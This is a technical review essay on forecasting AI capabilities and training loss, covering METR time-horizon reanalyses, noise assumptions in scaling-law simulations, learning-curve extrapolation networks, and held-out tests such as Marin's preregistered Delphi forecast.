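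Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In October 2026 they reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using the data to estimate a rising curve of difficulty against log human time, shared by all the systems. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

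Their two models predicted left-out tasks better than METR's method on all 12 measures they tried, with the largest gains for systems whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

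Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their models do not use release dates. But their result means that the trend's shape depends partly on the conversion from ability to human time. If that conversion flattened again for tasks longer than 30 hours, steady gains in ability would produce a sudden jump in the time horizon, while if it steepened, the same gains would look like a slowdown. METR's suite had no tasks that long when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it.

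### A recovery test for the shape of the trend

Only Ho and colleagues ran a recovery test, and theirs covered steady growth and sudden acceleration but no plateau. Ge and colleagues, Moss, and Nguyen and Fithian compared curves on real results. METR's SIMEX analysis simulates extra noise on real data, so the true horizons remain unknown. A test of the disputed question would work as follows:

1. Choose several true trends that fit the real horizons about equally well, including a steady exponential, a sudden and a gradual acceleration, a single jump, and a levelling-off.
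2. Simulate a pool of AI systems from each trend at real release dates, with varying ability, and let the analysis select the leaders from their measured results.
3. Simulate about eight attempts by each system at 228 tasks. Repeated attempts should resemble each other, because Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of real sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.
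4. Add errors to the human task times, with larger errors where METR had only an estimate.
5. Estimate the horizons by METR's method, then fit every candidate trend with the same objective. Repeat the comparison with errors in minutes and errors in logarithms.
6. Choose a trend by a rule fixed in advance, and record how often the choice is wrong and how far off the forecast is one and two years later.

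With 1,000 simulated datasets per trend, an error rate near 16% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Fitting each type of trend to data simulated from every type would also show which errors are most common, such as mistaking a plateau for an exponential.

A simpler calculation estimates how often an analyst would choose the wrong trend. It uses the 15 release dates from Ge and colleagues and compares a steady exponential with one alternative at a time. D is the square root of the sum of squared residuals from a least-squares straight line fitted to the alternative's log horizons, ln h, at those dates. If each log horizon has independent normal noise with standard deviation s, an analyst who picks the closer shape is wrong with probability Φ(−D/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

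An error of a factor of two in either direction at 95% confidence implies s = 0.35, and METR's R² implies about the same scatter. The early doubling time is seven months in every row.

| Alternative to a steady exponential | D | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time falls to four months in April 2024 | 1.30 | 3% |
| Levelling-off with inflection in June 2025 | 0.70 | 16% |
| The same, with three more leading models by June 2026 | 1.15 | 5% |
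| Levelling-off with inflection in June 2026 | 0.31 | 33% |

Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The data available to Ge and colleagues could reveal a large acceleration that began 19 months earlier, but little about a slowdown that was only starting. Data on three more leading models would have helped considerably. These rates are probably optimistic because the analyst in this calculation knows the exact shape of the alternative trend. Real errors may also be similar for models released close together.

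An acceleration and a slowdown can also make each other harder to detect, because on these dates they bend the logarithmic trend in opposite directions and in almost the same places. If the levelling-off in the second row had followed the acceleration in the first, the analyst would mistake the combined curve for a steady exponential 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the acceleration alone.

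## How closely simulated runs resemble real training

A method that works in simulation can fail on real runs if the noise in real losses differs from the simulated noise. Some results don't depend on noise. For example, Czech and colleagues found the bias of Approach 2 in noise-free losses, so it should appear wherever the loss surface and the grid of runs have the shapes they simulated. But noise does affect which method has the largest errors, how often an interval contains the true value, and how many runs a laboratory needs to distinguish two curves.

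Most scaling-law simulations make four assumptions:

- Each run has its own random error, independent of the others and normally distributed.
- The errors have the same typical size at every scale.
- The true losses follow one smooth law.
- Every run is equally well tuned.

### Residuals from six real experiments

Czech and colleagues based their noise levels on six real IsoFLOP experiments. These were the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, the Llama 3 runs, three experiments from the open Marin project, and one from the survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer. Czech's team applied the filters from their Llama 3 reanalysis, dropped any budget left with fewer than six runs, then fitted Approach 3 and measured the residuals.

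The realistic noise range of 0.01 to 0.05 comes from these residuals, but not all of the scatter comes from training. The reconstructed Chinchilla losses, for example, also contain errors from reading the graph. In the harder comparison of five fitting methods, two thirds of the simulated datasets had noise above this range, up to 0.2, so the worst-case errors are probably larger than a typical laboratory should expect.

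In most of the six experiments, the spread of the residuals did not clearly vary with the compute budget. This is only weak support for the assumption of constant noise, because there are often few runs at a given budget. With ten runs at each of two budgets, a test would detect a 1.5-fold difference in standard deviation at most about a quarter of the time.

The fit also included a separate compute correction for each budget. This correction can absorb an error shared by all runs at that budget, so the residuals contain little information about shared errors. These errors could change how the fitting methods compare. If every run at one budget has a loss 0.02 too high, the IsoFLOP curve moves up but its minimum stays in the same place, so Approach 2 still finds the right model size. Approach 3 fits all the budgets together, so the same error can distort its whole fitted surface. The simulations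 gave every run an independent error, so they may have made Approach 3 look better than it would with shared errors.

The outliers that Czech and colleagues removed are further evidence against independent normal noise. One of their filters predicted each run's loss from a smooth curve through the other runs at its budget, and flagged runs whose loss was unusually far from the prediction. It flagged 28 runs across the six experiments, all at the ends of their curves. If outliers occurred at random on curves of ten runs, only about one in five would be at an end. The filter may cause part of this pattern, because a curve through the other runs must extrapolate to an end point. But the models at the ends are also unusually small or large for their budgets, so their training settings may suit them less well.

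In Approach 2, an outlier's effect on the estimated best model size depends on where it falls on the curve. Suppose a laboratory trains 15 models on a ±8× grid at 10^19 FLOP, and the losses follow the symmetric surface from the first section. A loss that is 0.1 too high moves the estimate by about 6% if it occurs at one end of the curve, but doesn't move it if it occurs at the middle run.

A normal distribution also poorly represents occasional large failures, such as a run that ends during a loss spike (a sudden jump in the loss). If 5% of runs have errors ten times the usual size, the overall standard deviation is 2.4 times that of an ordinary run. Using this figure for every simulated run would make most runs too noisy, yet would almost never produce an error as large as the worst real ones. Removing the outliers before calibrating would give ordinary runs the right noise but leave out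 the failures entirely. A more realistic simulation would draw most errors from a narrow distribution and a few from a wide one.

### Errors that several runs share

A residual combines several kinds of error. Two runs with identical settings reach slightly different losses because the random seed changes the initial parameters and often the order of the training data. The settings also suit the model better in some runs than in others, and the fitted formula may be slightly wrong.

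Only repeated runs of the same model can isolate the effect of the seed. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.03 for the residuals and 0.01 for repeated runs, the seed accounts for a ninth of the variance. The rest comes from tuning and from the formula, and these errors may be similar in neighbouring runs.

Errors are most strongly shared among checkpoints, the saved versions of one model at different points in training. Suppose a laboratory uses 20 checkpoints from a single run, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Their average then estimates the height of the curve only as precisely as 1.2 independent runs would. An analyst who treated them as 20 independent runs would calculate a 95% interval that was four times too narrow and contained the true value only 37% of the time. Checkpoints can still improve a forecast, because an error common to all of them cancels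 when the analyst measures the slope within the run. To reproduce this, a simulation should give each run one error shared by all its checkpoints and a separate error for each checkpoint.

Whole studies can share errors too. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) asked 127 members of a graduate course to follow the same written protocol. Each trained standard models, such as random forests and linear regressions, on three of 18 datasets. They used seven training-set sizes, from 1% to 100% of the available training data, and fitted a power law with a floor to each set of seven errors. Everyone used the same random seed, but the protocol left some choices open, such as how to handle missing values.

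For the same model and dataset, the standard deviation of the fitted exponents across participants averaged about 14% of the mean. If the exponent is 0.5, changing it by 14% changes the predicted error above the floor by a factor of 1.6 over a thousandfold increase in data. Seven points are barely enough to determine three unknowns, so the fitting probably magnified small differences in the measured errors. Language models may also behave quite differently. Still, the experiment shows uncertainty that repeated seeds cannot reveal, because a participant's choices affected every point on the curve.

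Ding also found that fixed training settings can change the shape of a curve. Lasso, a type of linear regression that pushes coefficients towards zero, set them all to zero when it had little data, so its error stayed flat at first instead of falling. 24% of the lasso fits had an R² above 0.8, compared with 92% for boosted decision trees.

Tuning that gets worse with scale causes a less visible error. A laboratory may try hundreds of settings for its smallest models but only one for its largest. Take the curve L = 1.7 + 1.5x^(-0.15) from earlier sections, and suppose poor tuning adds nothing to the loss at x = 1, 0.01 at x = 100 and 0.02 at x = 10,000. A power law fitted to these three losses has a floor of 1.74 instead of 1.70. It predicts that a loss of 1.85 needs a compute of 22 million instead of 4.6 million.

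Random noise of 0.02 would average out over many repeated runs, but this error would remain. How much it matters depends on how well the large target run is tuned. At x = 10,000,000, the fitted curve predicts a loss of 1.864, while a well-tuned model would reach 1.834. If tuning continued to worsen at the same rate, the loss would be 1.869, close to the forecast. A simulation therefore has to specify tuning quality for the target run as well as the small runs.

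In the real experiments by Porian and colleagues, by contrast, unsuitable settings harmed small models the most. An experimenter who does not know which pattern applies can simulate both.

### Irregular learning curves

A power law with a floor always falls, and by less with each additional unit of data, but real curves sometimes do neither. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error rates of more than 20 standard learning algorithms changed with the amount of training data on 72 datasets. It repeated each measurement 25 times and counted a violation of either pattern only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

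About 14% of the curves broke at least one of the two rules. Some rose to a peak before falling again, and others got worse with more data and had not recovered by the end of the curve. The same kind of test found only 8% irregular curves in an older database, which had a quarter as many training-set sizes per unit of log scale. Most scaling studies of language models have even fewer points per curve, so they could easily miss a bump.

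The irregularities were concentrated in certain algorithms. For decision trees, 1.5% of curves were irregular, compared with 28% for the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. Putting the input features on a common scale removed most of the network's irregularities, and some of its peaks came from an interaction between batch size and the amount of data. The algorithms were run with default settings, so the 14% figure does not estimate how often carefully tuned language models would produce irregular curves. Yan and colleagues leave the effect of tuning to future work.

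A four-parameter power law fit irregular curves, meaning those that rose somewhere, much worse than curves that always fell. The typical mean squared error was more than ten times larger for the irregular curves, which corresponds to errors about three times as large. This comparison used only the observed points, so it does not measure forecast accuracy.

### Networks that learn from simulated curves

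A more direct test of realism is to train a forecasting method entirely on simulated curves and apply it to real ones. A prior-data fitted network works in this way:

1. Draw a curve at random from a prior, which specifies what shapes and noise levels are plausible.
2. Show the network the first part of the curve and hide the rest.
3. Train the network to assign high probability to the hidden values.
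4. Repeat with millions of simulated curves.
5. Give the trained network the first part of a real curve. It returns a probability distribution for each later point without any further fitting.

In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to curves of performance over training time. They trained their network, LC-PFN, on 10 million simulated curves. Each was a weighted sum of three simple growth curves with independent normal noise, typically about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

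The researchers compared LC-PFN with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard method that samples many plausible curves. On 10,000 new simulated curves, the best version of LC-PFN gave more accurate probabilities than the best version of MCMC and ran about 2,000 times faster. They then tested both methods on 20,000 real curves from four public collections. With the same prior, LC-PFN ranked above MCMC on three collections and about equal to it on the fourth. The ranking from the simulation therefore largely held on the real curves, though average ranks do not measure how large the errors were.

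Adriaensen and colleagues also used LC-PFN to stop unpromising training runs early. On 45 of 53 tasks, it found good models two to six times faster than running every model to the end. It failed on all three tasks from the NAS-Bench-201 collection, as did simpler stopping rules. They suggest that the cause was an inflection point in the learning curves for those tasks, which the prior did not include. They also say that a better prior should include features such as correlated noise of varying size.

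*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* describes NSL-PFN, a later network designed for scaling curves. The researchers trained it on 1.6 million simulated curves of three kinds. Some fell smoothly, some fell with one to three breaks, and others fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The noise level varied between curves, with a median of about 0.02.

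The table shows the results on 324 real curves. Errors are root mean squared errors in the logarithm, which are close to percentage errors when small. "Best formula" is whichever of five directly fitted formulas was most accurate on that set, which could be known only after seeing the results. The last column gives the typical gap between NSL-PFN's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, calculated from the published calibration scores.

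| Real curves | Number | LC-PFN | Best formula | NSL-PFN | Calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 23 |
| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 34 |
| Large language models | 192 | 2.9% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 25 |
| Double descent | 16 | 7.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 29 |

NSL-PFN had the lowest average error on every set, so a method trained on simulated curves can forecast real ones. Its probabilities were less reliable than its central forecasts. A calibration gap of 25 points would mean, for example, that events given an 80% probability happened 55% of the time. NSL-PFN was still better calibrated than the alternatives on three of the four sets.

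The gaps may partly reflect how the score treats each curve. Forecasts for later points on a curve tend to miss in the same direction, either too high or too low. If the researchers calculated the score separately for each curve, even perfectly calibrated probabilities could produce a typical gap of about 40 points. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that NSL-PFN is overconfident.

LC-PFN's results show that a prior can be realistic for one kind of curve but not another. On the language-modelling curves in the second set, LC-PFN had an error of 11.5%, compared with 0.1% for a power law with a floor. It had learned from simulated curves of performance over training time, whereas the language-modelling curves show performance against the amount of training data.

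The researchers also trained versions of NSL-PFN on simpler sets of simulated curves to test which features of a simulation matter for forecasting real runs.

| Simulated training curves | Image | Language | Large language models | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws that level off | 6.4% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| Curves with a slow start | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Both kinds | 3.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
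| Both kinds, with breaks | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Both kinds, with breaks and rises | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Mixing the two basic shapes reduced the error on three of the four sets, and adding breaks also reduced it on three. Adding curves that rise reduced the error on double descent by about a third but made the language forecasts worse. The paper suggests that the language curves are too simple for this addition to help. So a more varied simulation is not always more realistic for a particular laboratory's runs.

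Two choices limit how much this success proves. The researchers adjusted the prior by eye until its curves resembled real ones from several fields. If those real curves included the test curves, the test was not fully independent. The researchers also never hid from the network a break that followed a falling section, because they considered such breaks too hard to predict. NSL-PFN therefore learned to extend a falling curve along its current trend. In one double-descent example where only the first fall was visible, it did not predict the rise that followed.

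### Checking a simulation against real runs

Researchers can check how realistic a recovery test is by treating simulated and real data in exactly the same way. This is especially important when filtering. For example, with 15 runs on a ±4× grid on the symmetric surface, the filter for weak curvature would remove the 10^21 FLOP budget about three quarters of the time at a noise level of 0.05, but almost never at 0.01.

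At the higher noise level, the budget would pass the filter mainly when noise had raised its measured curvature to at least about 1.5 times the true value. The filter would also remove large budgets more often than small ones, because large budgets have flatter loss curves. An experimenter who filters real data but not simulated data would miss both effects.

After the same filtering and fitting, the experimenter can compare features of the two sets of residuals:

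- their standard deviation at each budget
- the number of outliers and their positions on the curves
- the correlation between neighbouring runs or checkpoints
- the number of runs and budgets that the filters removed

With 1,000 simulated datasets, the experimenter can see where the real value of each feature falls among the simulated values. If the real data have more outliers than 990 of the simulated datasets, the simulation is probably missing a source of error. The comparison should also include the quantity of practical interest. Czech and colleagues' simulation of Llama 3 fails this check because it reproduced only a small part of the waste they estimated from the real runs. They acknowledge that the flaws in real grids do not follow the convenient pattern they simulated.

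Judging realism by eye is less precise, but a blind test can make it more objective. The experimenter hides one plot of real residuals among 19 plots of simulated residuals and asks a colleague to pick the one that looks different. If the simulation is realistic, the colleague has a 5% chance of picking the real plot.

Another option is to use real residuals as the noise:

1. Fit a law to the real runs and calculate the residuals.
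2. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and add them to the fitted losses.
3. Fit the new dataset, make the forecast, and repeat many times.

This preserves the real share of large errors without assuming a normal distribution. But the residuals are slightly too small, because the curve was fitted to the same data. With 15 runs and five unknowns, the experimenter should multiply them by about 1.2, the square root of 15/(15 − 5). With 133 runs, the correction is only 2%.

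Drawing residuals at random also destroys any pattern in them. If errors are larger at the ends of each curve, the experimenter can keep each residual with its own run and reverse its sign at random. If checkpoints from the same run have similar errors, all the residuals from that run should stay together and change sign together. Neither method can correct a wrong formula. If the fitted law is too high for all the large models, randomly reversing the signs makes this consistent error look like noise.

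The crossed tests described earlier can reveal such errors because they simulate data from several laws. Czech and colleagues measured wasted compute on four published loss surfaces, but all four share the Chinchilla formula. Crossed tests work best when combined with several kinds of noise, because the formula and the noise can interact. For example, a missing floor may show up as a pattern in the residuals when the noise is independent, but shared errors of the same size could hide it.

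## What predictions of larger real runs have shown

Even in a realistic simulation, the experimenter chooses the true curve and the noise. A held-out test instead uses the trend and noise of real training runs. The researcher fits a scaling law to small runs, forecasts the results of larger runs left out of the fit, and compares the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast errors will reflect any mismatch between the formula and the real trend, as well as any noise that no simulation includes.

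Unlike in a simulation, the true parameters of a real run are unknown, so even a good forecast does not prove that the fitted floor or exponent is right. A laboratory can rarely afford more than one run at the largest scale, and nobody can check a forecast for models larger than anyone has trained. Zhao and Ren point out that changing the optimisation or the data can change the curve itself, so success with one training recipe may not carry over to the next.

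### Judging formulas by their forecasts

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued for judging scaling laws by their forecasts instead of their fit. In their main example, they used an image classifier's error rates after up to 500 million training examples to forecast its error after one to two billion. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly overlapped on the observed data, but 0.24 gave the closest fit and 0.40 gave the best forecast. Halving the gap between the error and its lower limit takes 18 times as many examples with an exponent of 0.24, compared with 5.7 times as many with 0.40.

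They compared four formulas for the error ε after x training examples:

- a plain power law: ε = βx^(−c)
- a power law with a floor: ε = ε∞ + βx^(−c)
- a shifted power law: ε = β(1/x + γ)^c
- their own formula: (ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^(−c)

In the last formula, ε₀ is the error rate from guessing. The curve can stay close to ε₀ while the model has learned little, before it becomes a power law. Setting α = 0 gives the second formula. The researchers first tried the formulas on an artificial classification problem in which 20% of the labels were wrong, so they knew the floor was 0.2. The ordinary power law with a floor was accurate only when they discarded the early part of the curve, while their formula was accurate with or without that part.

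On real learning curves, they fitted formulas to the first half of the data range and forecast the second half. Their formula gave the best forecast on more than 70% of 72 image tasks. The table shows the range of errors on five translation models and five language models.

| Formula | Translation | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 17–26% | 1.5–2.3% |
| Power law with a floor | 1.3–5.6% | 0.06–0.19% |
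| Shifted power law | 1.6–8.9% | 0.07–0.52% |
| Their formula | 1.0–3.0% | 0.03–0.19% |

Leaving out the floor made forecasts less accurate in both fields, but the extra parameter in the paper's own formula made little difference for language models. These forecasts extended only to twice the data used for fitting, a much easier test than predicting a run with hundreds of times the compute.

A laboratory can't choose an exponent by its forecast error without seeing the results of the larger runs. In practice, it has to hold out the largest runs it can afford from the fit, use them to choose between formulas, and then extrapolate beyond them with no further check.

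### Typical errors for published models

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, reports the broadest set of held-out tests. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published models from over 40 families, each time forecasting the loss of the largest model in the family. The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. They argue against expecting much better, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, so the fitted laws did improve the forecasts.

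A 4% error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. On the curve used in earlier sections, L = 1.7 + 1.5x^(−0.15), a model at x = 1,000,000 has a loss of 1.89. A model with about a ninth of the compute would have a loss 4% higher, and reaching a loss 4% lower would take 30 times the compute. A developer can use a forecast with this much error to decide whether a major change to the training recipe is worthwhile, but it is too imprecise for judging small changes.

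The researchers advise including losses from earlier in training, except those from the first 10 billion tokens, when the loss often spikes or rises. For some models, including the OPT and Pythia families, discarding these early checkpoints reduced errors of more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. They also recommend using at least five models. Models closer in size to the target generally helped, but a single unusual model could spoil the fit, and cross-validation on the smaller models did not identify it.

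The largest errors came when the researchers took the effect of model size from an earlier study and estimated only the scaling law's other parameters. This shortcut worked well for the OLMo family, where checkpoints of models with one billion parameters predicted a seven-billion-parameter model to within 1%. But for OPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the error was 37% when the largest fitted model had 8.7 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 15% when it had 30 billion.

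Most of these developers did not design their models for forecasting, and training settings often differed within a family. The results therefore show how well an outsider can forecast from published models. A laboratory that plans its small runs to support forecasts may do much better.

### The Delphi forecast and other successes

The Delphi models provide the best evidence that it can. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 628 billion tokens. The team fitted the forecast to 81 runs that used between 3×10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP. The target run used 10^23 FLOP, 333 times as much as the largest of them. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. On the illustrative curve above, an error that large is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 14%.

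All the runs used the same architecture, optimiser and type of learning-rate schedule, and a fixed rule adjusted the learning rate for longer runs. This reduces the risk that the settings suit some model sizes better than others.

A later analysis, *Meta Models* (2026), suggests that a forecast's accuracy depended on the method as well as the runs used to fit it. It tested several methods on seven held-out Delphi runs, three each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and the one at 10^23. The Delphi team's forecast had an average error of 0.0182 nats. The Chinchilla formula, the most popular one, was fitted to the same 81 runs and had an average error of 0.149 nats, about eight times as large.

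The same analysis suggests that the 0.2% error was partly luck. For a loss between 2 and 3 nats, 0.2% is 0.004 to 0.006 nats. If both sources measure the same loss, the team's errors on the six smaller held-out runs must have averaged about 0.02 nats, even though those runs were closer to the fitted data. The most accurate method in *Meta Models*, which used a neural network to correct the errors of a Chinchilla fit, was instead less accurate at the largest budget. It missed by about 0.032 nats there and 0.005 at the two smaller budgets. A single run at the largest budget is not enough to tell which method is more reliable that far from the fitted data.

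Forecast accuracy also depends on how far the predicted run is from the fitted runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training for these models, lets readers remove the largest runs from the fit. The forecasts get worse without the largest budget, and the fit eventually collapses as more budgets are removed.

Marin has since registered a second forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and the team predicted a loss of 2.252. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the run reached a lower loss than predicted. This is still a forecasting error, and a developer who relied on the forecast would have budgeted more compute than necessary.

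Forecasts have also succeeded outside language modeling. In *Predict before you train* (2026), particle physicists fitted the loss of models trained on collision data, using 136 combinations of model size and compute up to 3×10^18 FLOP. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the best result. They then trained five more models with up to 3.4×10^20 FLOP. The forecasts missed the losses of these models by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

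Accuracy in these tests depends heavily on the formula and the training recipe. When Videau and colleagues used lower-compute runs in part of the Farseer collection to forecast the 112 runs that used the most compute, their coupled surface had an average error of 0.60%, compared with about 2.3% for the additive Chinchilla surface. The additive surface's error was highest, at 3.5%, near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, where developers most want accuracy. In the small-model experiments by Lourie and colleagues, reducing the learning rate towards the end of training lowered the squared prediction error on larger test models by 98%.

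### How robust the Chinchilla advice is

The Chinchilla team's advice on dividing compute between model size and training data has had one prominent test at scale. Guided by its scaling laws, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger ones. This result supported using smaller models and more data than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, but one model could not show that 20 tokens per parameter was better than 10 or 40.

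In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested whether the Chinchilla paper's advice would hold up despite errors in the data behind it. They noticed that the parameter counts printed in that paper did not match the usual formula for models of the stated dimensions, with discrepancies averaging 7.4% and reaching 15.2%. Refitting the loss surface with three different sets of counts barely changed the results, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

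They then distorted the counts deliberately, in four ways:

- Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio, but the ratio stayed constant as compute grew.
- Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute.
- Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes had a similar effect.
- Adding random errors mainly widened the confidence intervals.

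The second distortion is the most realistic, because leaving out embeddings has a similar effect. Shifting every model's parameter count by amounts from about −40 million to +40 million moved the exponent α from 0.20 to 0.48. If β is 0.37, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, the best model size would grow with compute C as C^0.65 for the lowest α and C^0.43 for the highest. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended sizes would come to differ by a factor of more than four. These shifts are extreme, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the main results withstand sizable errors. But their experiment refits the same small runs, so it tests how sensitive the advice is to its inputs without testing whether the advice is right for larger models.

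### Failures to predict benchmark scores

Developers usually care less about loss than about scores on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. Forecasts of these scores have a much weaker record than forecasts of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that language models scale reliably on such tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow a simple function of the loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

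Lourie, Hu and Cho measured how closely the scores followed a curve, not how well the curve predicted held-out models, so the 61% is not the share of forecasts that fail. A sudden jump may follow an S-shaped curve that a different formula could describe, and a smooth trend can still bend later.

Researchers give three reasons for the irregular results: the task itself, the text used to measure the loss, and the experimental setup. On the question-answering task CoQA, models trained on one collection of web text appeared better than models trained on another at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on web text. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, whose setup differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. On BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models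 covered too narrow a range of losses.

Random variation adds to the problem. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses will typically score within about four percentage points of 25%. A small model that has learned enough to score 28% on average is therefore hard to distinguish from one that has learned nothing.

Marin's team tried to avoid this problem by forecasting in two steps. It first predicted a "soft" measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which improves steadily even while the score is close to chance. It then converted this measure into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The team needed those models because every Delphi run in the fit was below about 10^21 FLOP, where Delphi models scored near chance. The forecast therefore assumes that probabilities relate to scores in the same way in Delphi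 as in the other models.

Errors in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose a four-option test has a ceiling of 100%, and the score rises from 10% to 90% of the way from chance to that ceiling as the soft measure improves by 0.2. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the soft measure then changes the predicted score by about eight percentage points.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested the two-step method on Delphi with different numbers of models held out. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but when enough of the larger models were held out, the prediction of the soft measure from compute became inaccurate, and so did the predicted scores. This result is informative because the error arose in the step that most resembles an ordinary loss forecast. An independent test would still be useful, since the paper used the method as a baseline for its own alternative.

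*Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper by Lourie and other colleagues, offers a partial way around the problem. It cites evidence that models trained on the same data reach the same scores when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. A developer comparing two architectures could then choose the one with the better loss curve without predicting any scores. This does not help with choosing training data, because changing the data changes how loss relates to scores. It also does not tell a developer when a model will acquire a particular skill.

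*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* cites the DataDecide project, which tried using eight versions of a scaling law to choose data. None did better than a simple baseline that used results from a single model size.

### Which forecasts become public

The published record probably makes forecasts look more reliable than they are, because laboratories have much more reason to announce successful forecasts than failed ones. For example, if half of all forecasts succeed, and laboratories publish every success but only a quarter of the failures, 80% of published forecasts will be successes. Collections of published models have a similar bias, since developers may never release models from runs that went badly.

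A researcher who already knows the outcome can also try several formulas, ranges of data or definitions of the loss. If each of five methods has an independent 20% chance of landing within 1% of the true loss, at least one will do so about two-thirds of the time. Most of the tests above are retrospective in this sense, including those by Choshen and colleagues, Videau and colleagues and *Meta Models*. They can still compare methods fairly if every method is tested on the same held-out runs, but their error rates may be lower than those of forecasts made in advance.

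Registering the forecast before training removes this freedom, so the Delphi result is stronger evidence than a single data point would usually be. Some selection remains, because teams that expect to succeed are the most likely to register. Both of Marin's forecasts also come from the same group.

### One accurate forecast and many possible curves

Delphi's success is compatible with the findings of Mlodozeniec and Frei, who included its 81 smaller runs among the four sets for which widely different curves fitted about equally well. Their bands show the range of forecasts consistent with the smaller runs, and the Delphi team's forecast was one that turned out to be close to the large run's result. Another analyst could have chosen a curve that fitted the smaller runs as well as the standard fit did but missed the large one.

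A rough calculation shows how likely a forecast is to succeed by luck. These curves' compute estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146, which on the illustrative curve at x = 1,000,000 corresponds to a band of forecasts 0.08 to 0.14 nats wide. If the true loss is near the middle of the band, a forecast picked at random from it will land within 0.2% of the truth 5% to 10% of the time. One success is therefore reasonable evidence that the Delphi team's procedure was better than a random choice among these curves, but it cannot show whether the procedure would succeed 90% of the time or only 50%.

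The new result also rules out only the curves that predict a different value at that point. For example, a successful forecast at 20 tokens per parameter would equally support the two surfaces described earlier, which agree at that ratio but imply very different optimal ratios. Delphi's small runs used varied ratios, which helps to distinguish such surfaces, but its largest run tested only one ratio, as did Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A successful forecast at 10^23 FLOP also would not rule out a sharp break in the curve at ten times that budget.

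More registered forecasts, each with an interval, would show how often the method works and whether its stated uncertainty is realistic. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* gives reason to doubt that it is. In a simulation based on data like those from the Pythia models, ordinary 95% intervals contained the results at all the larger scales only 61% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from requiring the result at every scale to fall inside its interval. If the intervals also contained single results only 61% of the time, they would contain about 12 of 20 registered results, rather than the expected 19.
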